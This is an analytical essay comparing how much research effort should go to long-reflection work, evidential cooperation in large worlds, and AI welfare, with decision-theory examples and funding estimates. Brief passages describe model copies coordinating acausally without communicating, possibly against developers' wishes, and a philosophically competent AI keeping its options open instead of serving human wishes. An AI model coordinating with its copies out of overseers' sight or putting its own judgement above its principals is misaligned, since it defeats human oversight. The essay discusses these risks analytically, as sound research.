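Most of the work published in 2025 and 2026 seems to have been proposals and essays. These make parts of the problem more tractable, because a researcher can now draft a treaty or test how well an AI system argues. It is still unclear how anyone would persuade the winner of a race to wait, and the probability of a long reflection may depend mainly on that. Until someone has a plan for doing so, the lower-tractability column is probably safer to use.

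### Whether capable AI will be good at philosophy

The hope for a quick reflection depends on AI systems doing most of the thinking. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, has worried for years that they may do it badly. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Fin Moorhouse, he discusses whether the wisdom of the leading AI systems will inevitably fall dangerously far behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. He also discusses whether people must solve *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future.

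One reason to expect AI to advance more slowly in philosophy than in science is that philosophical answers are hard to check. People also understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does, so they know better what to train a scientific system to do. Companies have more to gain from automating science, too. Even if a model has learned to do good philosophy, its users may not recognise it, or may not know which philosophers to ask the model to imitate.

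Dai has also complained that hardly anyone works on the problem. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), he observed that more people were visibly trying to improve how AI draws hands than how it reasons about philosophy.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic. Philosophy requires no physical experiments, so AI systems could do it quickly. Superintelligent systems could also find clever ways to build other systems that are good at it. And people presumably know some things about philosophy, so developers can plausibly reproduce whatever makes that knowledge possible. Forethought also describes a future in which developers have greatly improved today's kind of model, but it still can't answer every philosophical question. This would probably waste a lot of value, but it would leave a wise and reflective decision-maker in charge.

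These reasons are weaker than they look. A subject without experiments is quick to study, but it lacks the usual way to discover mistakes. A scheme for producing better philosophers helps only if someone can tell whether it has worked. A system that reproduced human philosophical ability could work on the big questions much faster, but that ability has left most of them in dispute.

Making AI systems somewhat better at philosophy might be worse than not improving them at all. Almost nobody now trusts an AI system to settle a philosophical question. If the systems came to sound much wiser without being much wiser, people might start to rely on them, and it would be hard to persuade them to stop.

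*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* discusses the worry that a philosophically competent AI would have moral doubts of its own, and so would try to keep its options open instead of simply serving human wishes. One reader suggested having some systems do philosophical research with no goals of their own, others use the findings to plan on behalf of people, and simple tools follow instructions. The reader was unsure whether this would avoid the conflict.

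In the model with four questions, suppose a reflection has only an even chance of answering each one correctly. Its expected value falls from 100 to about 29, and making the reflection one percentage point more likely adds 0.24 instead of 0.95. With a 90 per cent chance on each question, its expected value is about 81 and the gain is 0.76. Making a reflection more competent can therefore be worth as much as making it more likely, which favours research on AI and philosophy over work that only secures more time.

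In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai repeats his view that some problems probably can't be solved without a long pause in AI development. If he is right, arranging a good reflection is about as hard as arranging the pause. One critic agrees that some work on metaphilosophy belongs in a balanced portfolio, but wants its aim to be much narrower than solving every problem. The critic fears that people would otherwise set an impossible standard and then cite the failure to meet it as grounds for very costly policies.

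### Objections to the reflection itself

Some people object to the idea that a civilisation should spend thousands of years on moral philosophy. The LessWrong user _will_ replied that MacAskill and Ord meant that such a long delay would be worthwhile if it were necessary, and were not predicting one. Ten thousand years is a fifty-thousandth of the half billion years that Earth may have left, so the lost time matters little if the risk of catastrophe stays very low throughout. The delay could also be much shorter. Aldred reports that people in private discussions have taken seriously a reflection of only a few weeks, with very fast AI systems doing most of the work.

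Other critics think a long reflection would be harmful. The economist Robin Hanson titled a 2021 post *"Long Reflection" Is Crazy Bad Idea*, and the title of a 2022 essay describes the reflection as "the Great Stagnation". One concern is that a ban on irreversible decisions has to bind everybody, since a single group that sends out probes can defeat it. Some authority would have to be strong enough to stop every launch for as long as the reflection lasted. It might never give up that power, in which case the reflection would have caused the kind of lock-in it was meant to prevent.

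Suppose that an attempt to arrange a reflection leads either to a good one, worth 100, or to a permanent tyranny, worth −100. Doing without a reflection, worth 5, is then better if the chance of tyranny exceeds 47.5 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of tyranny would lower the gain from another percentage point from 0.95 to 0.75. So the objection reverses the ranking only if tyranny is about as likely as not, unless the tyranny would be far worse than the good future would be good.

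A looser kind of reflection might avoid the problem. Cotton-Barratt, whom Aldred quotes, doubts that the reflection has to be a separate phase. It could continue into the deep future, with people taking up new and perhaps local questions as they arose. This would require less central control and allow more growth, but some groups could then settle space before anyone knew what to do there.

Lukas Gloor raised a more philosophical objection in a comment on Aldred's list. He thinks there are probably no moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone believes, so a reflection might not have a single right answer. Small changes in the procedure might lead the same person to very different values, or the person might never feel ready to stop.

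He imagines someone who reflects in a comfortable house by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser and the power to run simulations in which copies of the person live other lives. The person still has to decide whom to bring along, which arguments to hear first, and whether to accept changes to their mind, and each decision could affect the result. Years alone might distort their judgement, but friends would bring loyalties and social pressure. Since the outside world is on pause, with no poverty or factory farming left to fight, the person might also lose the sense of urgency that now leads some people to devote their lives to a cause.

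Gloor also lists ways the process could go badly wrong. The person might find it so alienating that they settled their values on impulse to get it over with, or they might spend centuries in simulated pleasures and forget why they came. Attackers might simulate the process in advance to learn how to influence it. Some arguments might persuade almost anybody by exploiting weaknesses in the human mind. He imagines a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values for more of it, and would feel as if they had discovered a moral truth.

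Gloor says a person could avoid these failures in theory, though perhaps not in practice. He doesn't reject reflection, but he denies that waiting with an open mind is always best. People already have to use their judgement to design the procedure, so he sees no reason they can't also reach firm views on some moral questions now. They may even have better intuitions about familiar moral questions than about how to order thought experiments in virtual reality.

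His point applies to a civilisation as well as to one person, because a reflection can't settle its own starting rules. Somebody has to decide beforehand who takes part, and digital minds make that decision difficult. If they are excluded, the participants may ignore the beings their conclusions affect most, but if each digital mind has a vote, whoever can afford to make the most copies may control the result. Researchers will therefore have to provisionally answer at least one question about AI welfare before any reflection begins.

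## How much work acausal cooperation justifies

The commenter who ranked the long reflection first gave acausal trade as an example of a question it could settle. Some researchers think part of the work on acausal cooperation can't wait, because AI systems might adopt habits of reasoning that rule it out before any reflection has begun. Others think acausal cooperation shouldn't change what anyone does. Most of the dispute concerns evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2017 under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality".

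### From one twin to many strangers

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between a person and their exact copy. (Chi is the name Chi Nguyen posts under.) Each player presses one of two buttons. The "keep" button pays the player who presses it $1, and the "give" button pays the other player $2. If both give, each gets $2, and if both keep, each gets $1. If only one gives, that player gets nothing and the other gets $3.

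Keeping leaves a player $1 better off whatever the copy does, so it is the right choice under *causal decision theory*, which evaluates a choice by its effects. But an exact copy will reason the same way and press the same button, so each player gets $2 if they give and $1 if they keep. Giving is therefore the right choice under *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates a choice by the results a player should expect on learning that they have made it.

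The case for giving weakens quickly when the other player is less similar. Giving costs $1, and the giver gets $2 back only if the other player also gives, so giving is worthwhile only if it raises the probability that the other player gives by more than 50 percentage points. Chi and Aldred call this increase *acausal influence*. They expect it to be strong between near-copies, weaker between identical twins with different upbringings, and weaker still between a person and a random human, alien or AI system.

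Even weak influence on each distant agent can add up if the world is large enough to contain many of them. If giving away $1 makes each of a thousand distant agents 0.2 percentage points more likely to give $2 in return, the expected return is $4. The agents who help us needn't be the ones we help. Chi and Aldred imagine three agents who make decisions in very similar ways. A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. A can't help C, but if A gives, that is evidence that C will give too, in which case A gets $7 instead of $1.

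Civilisations in galaxies that will never be in contact can't send each other money, so one can benefit another only by doing something the other values wherever it happens. Someone who cares about suffering everywhere gains when a distant civilisation prevents some, but someone who only wants to eat ice cream has nothing to gain from ECL. The world probably contains enough agents for ECL if space is infinite, if eternal inflation produces endless further universes, or if quantum mechanics implies many parallel ones. Chi and Aldred disagree about whether a single finite universe would contain enough.

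ECL differs from acausal trade in the narrower sense, in which each party helps the other only if the other does the same. Traders who can't communicate have to predict each other, and if each does this by simulating the other, each simulation contains another, without end. *Acausal normalcy* points out that they could avoid this by writing arguments or formal proofs about each other instead. ECL doesn't require agents to make such predictions or check what the others do.

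A trader also benefits from knowing a lot about the other party, but in ECL such knowledge can be a disadvantage. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of replies to common objections, explains that a distant superintelligence might already know all our actions. Those actions would then be fixed from its point of view, so its own choice could no longer be evidence about them.

### When cooperation pays

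Chi and Aldred illustrate the general case with a million agents. Ten thousand of them, including you, share your values. The other 990,000 want things you neither like nor dislike, such as more paperclips. Each agent can defect, producing $1 worth of what it values, or cooperate, producing $3 worth of value spread evenly across what all million agents want. Since your group makes up 1 per cent of the agents, each cooperator produces 3 cents' worth of what you value. Your choice raises the probability of each agent with your values choosing the same way by 0.002, and that of each other agent by 0.001.

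| Source of value to you | If you defect | If you cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Your own choice | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| The 9,999 others with your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| The 990,000 with different values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | $21.00 | $30.33 |

If you defect, about 20 more agents with your values also defect (9,999 × 0.002), and each produces $1 for those values. If you cooperate, those 20 agents produce only 3 cents each, but 990 agents who would otherwise have made paperclips (990,000 × 0.001) also produce 3 cents each for your values. Agents who don't share your values therefore provide almost all the benefit of cooperating, while the cost is almost entirely the lost output of agents who do.

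The result therefore depends on how strongly your choice influences these two groups. If *q* is your influence on agents with different values and everything else stays the same, cooperating yields 0.63 + 29,700*q* dollars. This exceeds the $21 from defecting only if *q* is above about 0.00069, or 34 per cent of your influence on agents like yourself.

The threshold falls as cooperation becomes more productive. In a very large population where a fraction *a* of agents share your values and cooperating produces *g* times as much value as defecting, cooperation pays if

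influence on others ÷ influence on your own kind > (1 − *ga*) ÷ (*g*(1 − *a*))

When few agents share your values, this is roughly 1/*g*. With *a* at 1 per cent, the thresholds are:

| Value from cooperating, compared with defecting | Influence on others needed, compared with influence on your own kind |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 66% |
| 2 times | 49% |
| 3 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 9% |

The absolute strength of the influence matters much less. If both influences were a thousand times weaker in the same population, you should defect, because the $1 you could produce yourself would outweigh any effect through others. But if the population were also a thousand times larger, the totals would return to $21 and $30, so weak influence on each agent is not an objection to cooperating in a large enough world.

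Cooperation might achieve much more than defection because the first resources devoted to a goal often do the most good. A civilisation that mainly wants happiness could save most of the species within its reach using few resources, and one that mainly wants to preserve species could create a lot of happiness using few resources. The same resources can also serve more than one goal. If one civilisation values friendship and another values athletic achievement, both gain from minds that win at team sports with their friends. However, each civilisation may be best at pursuing its own goals, since the same surroundings shaped both its values and its abilities, and this would reduce the gains from cooperation.

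Nobody has measured either influence, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Nguyen and Aldred take no joint position on the real ratio, although Nguyen thinks it is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

### Whether evidence is a reason to act

Many academic philosophers accept causal decision theory, which implies that a choice should not depend on what it reveals about distant agents. Its critics point to cases where it seems to give bad advice. In one by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, you must choose between two bets on whether past events cause you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if they do and loses $1 if they don't. Bet 2 wins $1 if they do and loses $10 if they don't. Since you can't change the past, and Bet 1 pays $9 more either way, causal decision theory recommends Bet 1. But if you take Bet 1, you can be confident that past events did not cause you to take Bet 2, so you should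 expect to lose $1. If you take Bet 2, you should expect to win $1.

Evidential decision theory also has awkward cases. If a medical condition causes both a desire to smoke and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless, the theory seems to recommend not smoking, just because smoking would be evidence of having the condition. Its defenders reply that the desire is already evidence of the condition, so smoking provides no more. These disputes are unlikely to end soon.

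In 2021, MacAskill and his co-authors used expected value to argue that someone unsure which decision theory is right should usually act as evidential decision theory recommends. This argument is called the *evidentialist's wager*. If evidential decision theory is right, your choice also counts as evidence about what many similar agents will do, so much more is at stake. In Chi and Aldred's example, cooperating loses 97 cents if only your own choice counts and gains about $9.33 if the evidence counts too. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if you give evidential decision theory more than about a 9 per cent chance of being right. With a population a thousand times larger and the same influence on each agent, a chance of about one in ten thousand would be enough.

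The wager faces the same problem as moral parliaments, since two theories of rational choice may not measure stakes in the same units. It also can't show that evidential reasoning favours cooperation. If your influence on agents with other values were 15 per cent of your influence on agents who share yours, cooperating would yield less than $10, and even evidential decision theory would recommend defecting. A larger world would then increase the stakes in favour of defecting.

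For the same reason, the size of the universe doesn't make ECL more important than everything else. If our choices are evidence about what similar civilisations do, so is our decision to work on alignment, and many of those civilisations share our interest in it. In the example, counting this evidence raises the value of defecting from $1 to $21, even without any gain from cooperation. Oesterheld estimates that acting on ECL is worth as much to his values as multiplying his resources, and those of similar agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5. In Chi and Aldred's example, the multiplier is about 1.4. It could reach 5 only if cooperation produced at least five times as much value as defection, assuming that an agent's influence on other kinds of agents is no stronger than its influence on its own kind.

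### How ECL could change other priorities

Accepting ECL might change how much work to do on AI, extinction or suffering without justifying further research on ECL itself. Lukas Finnveden, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described these possible effects in 2023. He thinks people should mostly leave the details to later decision-makers, who will know more about what other civilisations value and will decide how to use the resources of space. It is therefore important that those decision-makers are able and willing to cooperate.

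Finnveden's most important implication therefore concerns AI systems. He estimates that ECL makes it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to make AI systems benefit other value systems. This applies even to AI that escapes human control. An AI that treated other civilisations decently would help some whose values partly match ours, and our effort to build it that way would be evidence that distant civilisations were doing the same.

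The share of a budget that a multiplier justifies depends on how valuable such work was to begin with, which Finnveden's figure does not measure. If the work would have received 2 per cent of a budget under the rule for logarithmic returns, a multiplier of 1.5 raises its share to 3 per cent and a multiplier of 10 raises it to 17 per cent. If it would have received only 0.1 per cent, a multiplier of 10 raises its share to just 1 per cent.

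The other effects are smaller. Preventing human extinction from causes other than AI becomes somewhat less valuable, because aliens might settle part of the space we would have used and ECL gives us a reason to care about their values. Finnveden doubts that this halves the value, because he would be surprised if ECL gave a random alien's values more than half the weight of our own, and because aliens probably wouldn't reach all of that space. A similar argument slightly reduces the importance of preventing AI takeover. The two reductions partly cancel, so the choice between these areas hardly changes.

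ECL may matter more for people who disagree about how to weigh happiness against suffering. If someone who hopes for a flourishing future helps prevent the worst futures, that is evidence that distant people who care mainly about suffering will help bring about good ones. Finnveden guesses that his decisions provide at least 10 per cent as much evidence about the decisions of people with different values as about those of people who share his own. He would therefore give those different values at least 10 per cent as much weight as his own, which justifies helping the people who hold them when they gain more than ten times what he loses.

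Concern about suffering might also be unusually common across the universe, since suffering is simpler to describe than a detailed vision of the good life. In Finnveden's example, ten times as many agents share your view of suffering as share your view of a good future, but their decisions are only half as closely linked to yours. Work against suffering then becomes five times as valuable. These numbers are illustrative, but a funder who accepted them would move far more money than one who only added ECL research to the budget.

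### ECL as a research area

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, has tried to compare ECL with alignment. He guessed that working out what ECL recommends and building an AI accordingly might be 20 per cent as good as building an aligned AI, and about 20 per cent as tractable, but later said both figures seemed too low. He also imagined an angel who reveals either everything relevant to ECL or everything relevant to alignment. Overall, he put the value of the ECL answers at 5 to 10 per cent of the value of the alignment answers.

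The comparison is useful, but it leaves out how hard it would be to find the answers without an angel. Chi and Aldred think that a suitable person who knows nothing about decision theory could reach the frontier of ECL research in about three months of half-time study, or around 260 hours. Nathan Young guessed that training people in AI welfare would take about three years. A few good researchers could therefore start on ECL quickly and wouldn't need much supervision. But the frontier may be quick to reach only because few people have worked on the subject, and reaching it quickly is no evidence that new researchers will make progress.

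As with AI welfare, the case for starting now depends on whether later people and AI systems would reach the same conclusions anyway. They are less likely to if people build a misaligned AI, or if the people who control an aligned one don't want it to consider ECL. Some commitments may also have to come early, because acausal influence could shrink as a civilisation learns more about others.

Nguyen, Oesterheld and Emery Cooper gave a more specific reason for urgency in a 2025 appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. They worry that AI systems will drift towards causal decision theory without anyone choosing it, and then keep it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, usually produces causal-style behaviour when several agents interact. A system that reasons causally will also tend to prefer that its successors do the same,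 even if they are more intelligent. Most people know little about decision theory, so they could easily pick up the same views from the language models they consult.

AI companies might prefer causal reasoning because it could make their systems easier to control. Copies of a model that treat their choices as evidence about one another could coordinate without communicating, possibly for purposes their developers wouldn't like. The three researchers think a developer could train particular systems to reason causally without permanently ruling out acausal cooperation, but only if it is careful.

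The obvious way to make AI systems cooperate acausally is to give them a decision theory that recommends it. But decision theory has so many open problems that Dai, commenting on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, said he thinks people are unlikely to solve it well enough in time. He would rather make AI systems competent at philosophy and let them solve decision theory before they decide anything important about ECL. This would move most of the effort from ECL to the work on AI and philosophy that a long reflection also needs.

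Nguyen agreed with much of this and admitted that one reason for not working on ECL full time was a lack of exciting ideas for interventions. There may still be useful work to do in the meantime. Researchers could test how different kinds of training affect a model's views on decision theory, and try to keep AI systems from weakening their acausal influence before they understand it. They could also try to make a misaligned AI easier to trade with, for example by giving it goals for which each extra unit of resources is worth less than the last.

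The Manifund project began with similar plans. The team had already published a set of decision theory test questions for language models, and wanted to use it to find out whether training a model to play games against itself changes the opinions it states. Donors gave $80,050, according to transactions on Nguyen's page. The team then turned to measuring and improving how language models reason about questions with no answer key, with philosophy as the main example, which in practice brought it much closer to Dai's position. It wanted useful AI assistants for research on acausal cooperation as early as possible, and expected other areas of AI safety to benefit too.

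Thomas Larsen, one of the funders, thought the team was somewhat likely to make no progress, because the subject is so difficult. He was also unsure whether progress would do good or harm. For example, training AI systems to engage in ECL might compete with aligning them. He still thought some people should work on it, and trusted this team to consider the risks. He noted that Good Ventures doesn't fund such research, so a small grant from someone else can make a large difference.

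### The case against changing anything

Chi and Aldred (2024) knew of no public critique of ECL, although academic philosophers had long argued about the decision theory behind it. The sceptics who have since published mostly accept that decision theory. DiGiovanni argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025) that agents may be much more closely correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, ECL may give no practical guidance to humans and early AI systems, and probably none to superintelligences either. DiGiovanni wrote the argument some time ago and has said it "basically holds up".

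In the example, if our choices are a tenth as much evidence about agents with other values as about agents who share ours, cooperation must produce more than nine times as much value as defection to be worthwhile. Finnveden's "at least 10 per cent" is therefore compatible with ECL recommending only exceptionally good bargains. If the true figure is 1 per cent, there may be hardly any bargains good enough.

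Jim Buhler made a similar case in a 2023 essay. He has since said that it doesn't necessarily reflect his current views and that DiGiovanni argues the point better, but the essay explains why the correlation might be so uneven. Two agents' decisions are linked only if they accept compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence. Small differences can break the link. The same person might reach a different conclusion about ECL in a different mood, or after hearing about it from a different person.

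Buhler asks whether a woman who has just eaten lunch is more likely to make the same choice as she did before lunch, or the same choice as a random distant agent who also believes in acausal cooperation. He expects most people to pick her earlier self. Agents who decide alike probably do so because they have a common origin, such as similar genes or experiences, which also tends to give them similar values. We therefore have the least to trade with the agents we influence most.

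Buhler thinks that even if we influence some agents with different values, we can't tell what they want, how common they are, or how to help them. Trying to benefit them would probably waste effort that could have gone to our own values. He recommends carrying on as if ECL didn't exist unless strong evidence appears, and he doubts it ever will.

Defenders reply that we don't need to know in detail what distant agents want. Agents who think about ECL probably prefer having more resources and more opportunities to trade, so making AI systems generally cooperative should help many of them. This answers Buhler's worry about distant agents' values better than the worry about uneven correlation. If our choice is hardly any evidence about theirs, helping them efficiently still gives us little reason to expect help in return.

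Their answer to the second worry is that very different agents may face the same abstract decision: whether to commit to helping everyone who makes the same commitment. A human writing an essay and an alien training an AI have different options, but both can make that commitment. A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* doubted that this works. When your future self has to give something up for other values, that concrete choice may be evidence only about agents facing similar concrete choices. If your future self can simply decide not to follow through, the earlier intention was not really a commitment. This objection seems strong for humans but is weaker for AI systems that can reliably bind themselves, which is another reason to think ECL matters mainly through AI.

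### Pascal's mugging and cluelessness

ECL can look like a *Pascal's mugging*, an argument that uses a tiny probability of an enormous payoff to justify something absurd. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts that this objection applies to anyone who is almost certain of causal decision theory and cooperates only because of the evidentialist's wager. For everyone else, it distinguishes a small chance of influencing each agent from a small chance of influencing any agent at all. With a million agents and an independent 0.1 per cent chance of influencing each, you will almost certainly influence between 900 and 1,100 of them. If you instead have a 0.1 per cent chance of influencing all million and otherwise influence none, the expected number is the same, but you will almost certainly achieve nothing.

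The real case probably lies in between, because a single fact about decision theory could make all the influences worthless at once. But acting on a 30 per cent chance that evidential reasoning is right is not giving in to a Pascal's mugging, since people regularly act on chances of that size.

*Cluelessness* is being unable to say whether an action's total consequences are good or bad, even in expectation. In a vast universe, our choices might be evidence about strange events we can't imagine, and these could outweigh every benefit we know about. Defenders of acausal cooperation answer that such effects, if they exist, accompany everything we do, including work on farm animal welfare. They also reject assuming a small world just to avoid the problem. They give a similar answer about infinite universes, where gaining $2 in each of infinitely many places seems no better than gaining $1, because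 both totals are infinite. Anyone who makes choices in an infinite world faces that difficulty, and several proposed theories avoid it.

These replies show that cluelessness is no special reason to reject ECL, but they don't make ECL's benefits easier to estimate. Vaccinating children has some effects that people can observe, even if its remote effects are unknown, whereas nobody can observe any of ECL's benefits. People who give less weight to estimates they can't check will therefore give ECL a smaller share.

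### None, a few people or a large share

Someone who accepts Buhler's argument in full should put no effort into ECL research. The same is true of someone who is certain of causal decision theory or doesn't care what happens beyond humanity's reach. But a person can doubt that anyone should act on ECL and still want some research on it.

Suppose there is a one in three chance that our influence on agents with other values is 60 per cent of our influence on agents who share our values, and otherwise it is zero. In Chi and Aldred's example, cooperating would gain about $15 in the first case and lose about $20 in the second, so without more information we should defect. Research that reliably revealed which case we are in would let us cooperate only in the first. That would add about $5 on average, or roughly a quarter, to the $21 from defecting. Buhler could still object that no research will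 reveal this, and the value of such research falls in proportion to the chance that he is right.

Christiano's guess leads to a small field. The rule for logarithmic returns gives ECL these shares of the combined effort on ECL and alignment:

| Value of the answers about ECL, compared with those about alignment | Share if equally tractable | Share if 10 times less tractable |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
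| 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 5% |

If Christiano's guess of 5 to 10 per cent is right, then under the right-hand column, between five and ten of every thousand people working on the two areas would work on ECL. That column seems more realistic, given Larsen's doubts and the shortage of interventions. The number would be lower still if later people are very likely to settle the matter anyway, unless Christiano's guess already allows for that.

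ECL would justify a large share of research effort only if answers about it were worth perhaps half as much as answers about alignment, and research were nearly as likely to find them. Christiano later said his figures were too low, which gives some support to a large share, but he didn't propose one. Much of the extra money would go to making AI systems cooperative and good at philosophy, which people may already fund for other reasons. Those projects need engineers and access to models more than specialists in acausal cooperation, so even a firm believer in ECL might hire only a few such specialists.

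## The three areas side by side

### Present money and people

The published figures for 2025 roughly match OscarD's guess that AI welfare gets 50 to 100 times less money than AI safety. The gap may have widened since, because funders are increasing AI safety spending so quickly.

The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven grantmakers, whose estimated giving adds up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough, because they count some money twice when one funder passes it to another, and some of the 2026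 figures were calculated by doubling the amount for the first half of the year.

What counts as AI safety is also unclear. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, plans to invest at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That sum includes life sciences, jobs and community programmes. Even the foundation's work on "AI resilience" covers natural disease outbreaks as well as model safety. The bulletin counts $250 million of the foundation's giving as AI safety money, based on the compiler's own estimate.

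Nobody seems to have published a total for AI welfare funding. In *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, Birnbaum (2026) thought it was probably in the low millions of dollars, compared with a few hundred million for AI safety. If "low millions" means $5 million, AI safety received about 110 times as much in 2025. For the ratio to be 100 to 1 in 2026, AI welfare would need $18 million.

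It might get that much. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work* invited applications on behalf of three funders. *Digital minds in 2025* calls this the first large funding call specifically for the field. A second call, Longview's *Request for Proposals*, closed in July 2026. It gave no total, but it offered typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million, and nine grants at the top of that range would reach $18 million. Macroscopic Ventures, one of the three funders in 2025, gave about $30 million that year, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. That money also paid for work on conflict and the misuse of AI, so Macroscopic spent less than $30 million on AI welfare. How much AI companies spend on the welfare of their own models is unknown.

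The gap in people is smaller. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in AI safety, 600 of them in technical work. The count relies on team pages, LinkedIn and published research. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true number of technical researchers might be 50 to 100 per cent higher. Birnbaum puts AI safety at a few thousand people and digital minds at fewer than 50. A grantmaker writing in *Digital sentience funding opportunities* also thought only a few dozen people worked full time on digital minds. If 50 people work on digital minds, the ratio is 22 to 1 using the count of 1,100, and 60 to 1 if "a few thousand" means 3,000.

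There appear to be no figures for the money or people devoted to long-reflection work or acausal research. The field growth analysis lists eight people at Forethought, which also works on many other subjects, and two at Formation Research, which studies lock-in. It lists five people at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which has done some research on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), and eight in the research group of the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. In 2024, only a couple of people in Conitzer's group were known to have worked on ECL. The AI safety total already includes all of these people, so the areas overlap.

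| Area | Money per year | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | About $550 million in 2025, perhaps $1.8 billion in 2026 | 1,100 to a few thousand |
| AI welfare | Probably low millions | Fewer than 50 |
| Long-reflection work | No figure | No figure, perhaps ten |
| Acausal research | No figure, but one project raised $80,050 | No figure, perhaps five |

The guesses of ten and five are only there to give a sense of scale.

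If returns are logarithmic and AI welfare has a hundredth of AI safety's weight, it should get a hundredth of AI safety's funding. Someone could arrive at that weight by judging that the two areas matter equally, that AI welfare is ten times less tractable, and that nine tenths of its value will come later without our help. The present ratio is therefore defensible, but it probably reflects what a few donors happen to be interested in more than anyone's calculation.

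### The arguments compared

The cases for the three areas differ in how much their supporters have tried to estimate:

| | AI welfare | Acausal research | Long-reflection work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed importance | Digital minds may account for most of the future's value | Answers worth 5–10% of the answers about alignment, by Christiano's first guess | More important than AI safety, according to Aldred |
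| Tractability | Low for theories of consciousness, higher for company policy | Unknown, with few ideas about what to do | About the same as AI safety, according to Aldred, who gives no calculation |
| Likely shape of returns | Steep for the first cheap measures, then nearly flat | Probably good for the first few researchers, unclear after that | Possibly small until the leading powers agree to wait, then a large jump |
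| Whether the work can wait | Theory mostly can, but field-building and company policy can't | The details can, but AI systems may form lasting habits of reasoning soon | The reflection can, but treaties and promises to share power can't |
| Proposed shares | 5% of the EA movement's resources; 0.2% of an AI project's; about 5% of what AI safety gets | None | None |

The last of the three shares for AI welfare comes from Kyle Fish, the model welfare researcher at Anthropic. In 2024 he wanted AI welfare to grow to about 5 per cent of the resources going into AI safety, and said he would want more rigorous models before it grew further. AI welfare now gets around 1 per cent of the money, so his proposal would mean roughly a fivefold increase.

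Nobody seems to have proposed a share for either of the other areas. Christiano compared the value of two sets of answers, which doesn't settle how to divide a budget, and Aldred ranked the long reflection above AI safety without saying how many people should work on it. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* lists AI welfare among its sixteen areas but doesn't name the other two, although macrostrategy could cover parts of both.

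All three areas are weakest on tractability. Birnbaum went to a conference on AI consciousness expecting digital minds to be one of the top causes, but left thinking that the stakes could be enormous and that people may have less influence over them than he had thought. Researchers have no reliable signs of consciousness to look for in AI systems, so they can't easily tell which measures help. Birnbaum also thinks that advocates have done too little to develop the argument that the future will contain vast numbers of digital minds.

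Longview Philanthropy is more optimistic about one part of the field. It says there should be at least ten times as much research applying theories of consciousness to AI systems. If Longview is right and returns are logarithmic, adding a researcher to this work now does at least ten times as much good as adding one when it has reached its ideal size. But Longview doesn't explain how it got this figure, and it is raising money for the work.

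### An illustrative calculation

The following calculation divides effort among the three areas and leaves out AI safety. It assumes logarithmic returns in every area, and its inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration.

Let *p* be the chance that a good long reflection, or some similar process, will settle the questions about AI welfare and acausal cooperation regardless of what anyone does now. Suppose that long-reflection work has a weight of 10 and that, if nobody ever returned to these questions, AI welfare would have a weight of 10 and acausal research a weight of 2. The discount for deferral multiplies the last two weights by 1 − *p*, which gives 10(1 − *p*) for AI welfare and 2(1 − *p*) for acausal research.

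If *p* is 0.9, the three weights are 10, 1 and 0.2, which add up to 11.2. Long-reflection work gets 10/11.2, or about 89 per cent of the effort. The first two rows below use the weights as given. The third changes only the stakes of acausal research, multiplying them by ten. The last two change the assumptions about long-reflection work.

| Assumptions | Long-reflection work | AI welfare | Acausal research |
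|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.9 | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| *p* = 0.3 | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| *p* = 0.3, acausal stakes ten times larger | 32% | 23% | 45% |
| *p* = 0.3, long-reflection work ten times less tractable | 11% | 74% | 15% |
| Weight of long-reflection work also multiplied by 1 − *p* | 45% | 45% | 9% |

Two people who agree on everything except *p* could give AI welfare 9 per cent or 38 per cent of the effort. But *p* doesn't affect how to divide effort between AI welfare and acausal research, because it discounts both equally. AI welfare gets five times as much as acausal research in both of the first two rows. That ratio depends on the stakes of acausal cooperation, and the third row shows that a tenfold change in them makes acausal research the largest area instead of the smallest. People who think ECL should change nothing and people who think it affects how we should build every powerful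 AI system disagree about those stakes by well over a factor of ten.

The fourth row shows how much the allocation depends on the first weight. If long-reflection work is ten times less tractable than assumed, its share falls from 54 per cent to 11 per cent.

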